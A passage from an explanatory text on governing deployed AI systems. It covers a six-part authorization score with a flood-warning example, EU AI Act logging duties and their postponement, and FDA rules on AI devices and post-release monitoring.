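| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Residents can challenge a decision not to warn them. |
| Revocation Readiness | What triggers withdrawal, and who carries it out? | If the alarm sounds, the officer returns to the official forecast. |

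The overall score is the lowest of the six, so one missing part is enough to withhold authorization. An average would let a town make up for a missing withdrawal plan with excellent monitoring, but monitoring is no use if nobody has the power to act on what it finds.

None of the score's six parts measures how often the system is right, so a useless flood system could get full marks if the town documented and monitored it properly. Konrad and colleagues intend the score to appear beside measures of capability, and say that passing only permits a use to be considered. The rule is also strict by present standards. When they rated existing rules in five fields, including medicine, credit and criminal justice, as high, medium or low on each part, every field had at least one low rating.

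### Legal duties to log and monitor

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, including some used in employment, credit, education and critical infrastructure. Such systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, and organisations that use the systems, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release.

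These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even when the rules apply, a log that meets them may not be a prediction record, because it need not match every prediction with its outcome. Six months of flood logs would also cover only one winter, so the town should keep its own logs for longer.

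The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices for stated uses. Its general device rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days of learning of them. Under guidance finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can also submit a plan for future changes to an AI device and, once the FDA authorizes the plan, make those changes without a new application for each one. For software that advises doctors, the FDA considers, under its 2026 guidance, whether doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software. This review requires reasons a doctor can assess, but not a full account of the model's internals.

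Konrad and colleagues consider monitoring after release the weakest part of the American system. They cite a 2024 review of 692 FDA-approved AI devices, which found that the documents for only 62 (9%) included a prospective study for surveillance after release. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without saying so in these documents. Incident reports cannot replace this monitoring because they count only failures, and calculating a success rate also requires the number of uses in which nothing went wrong.
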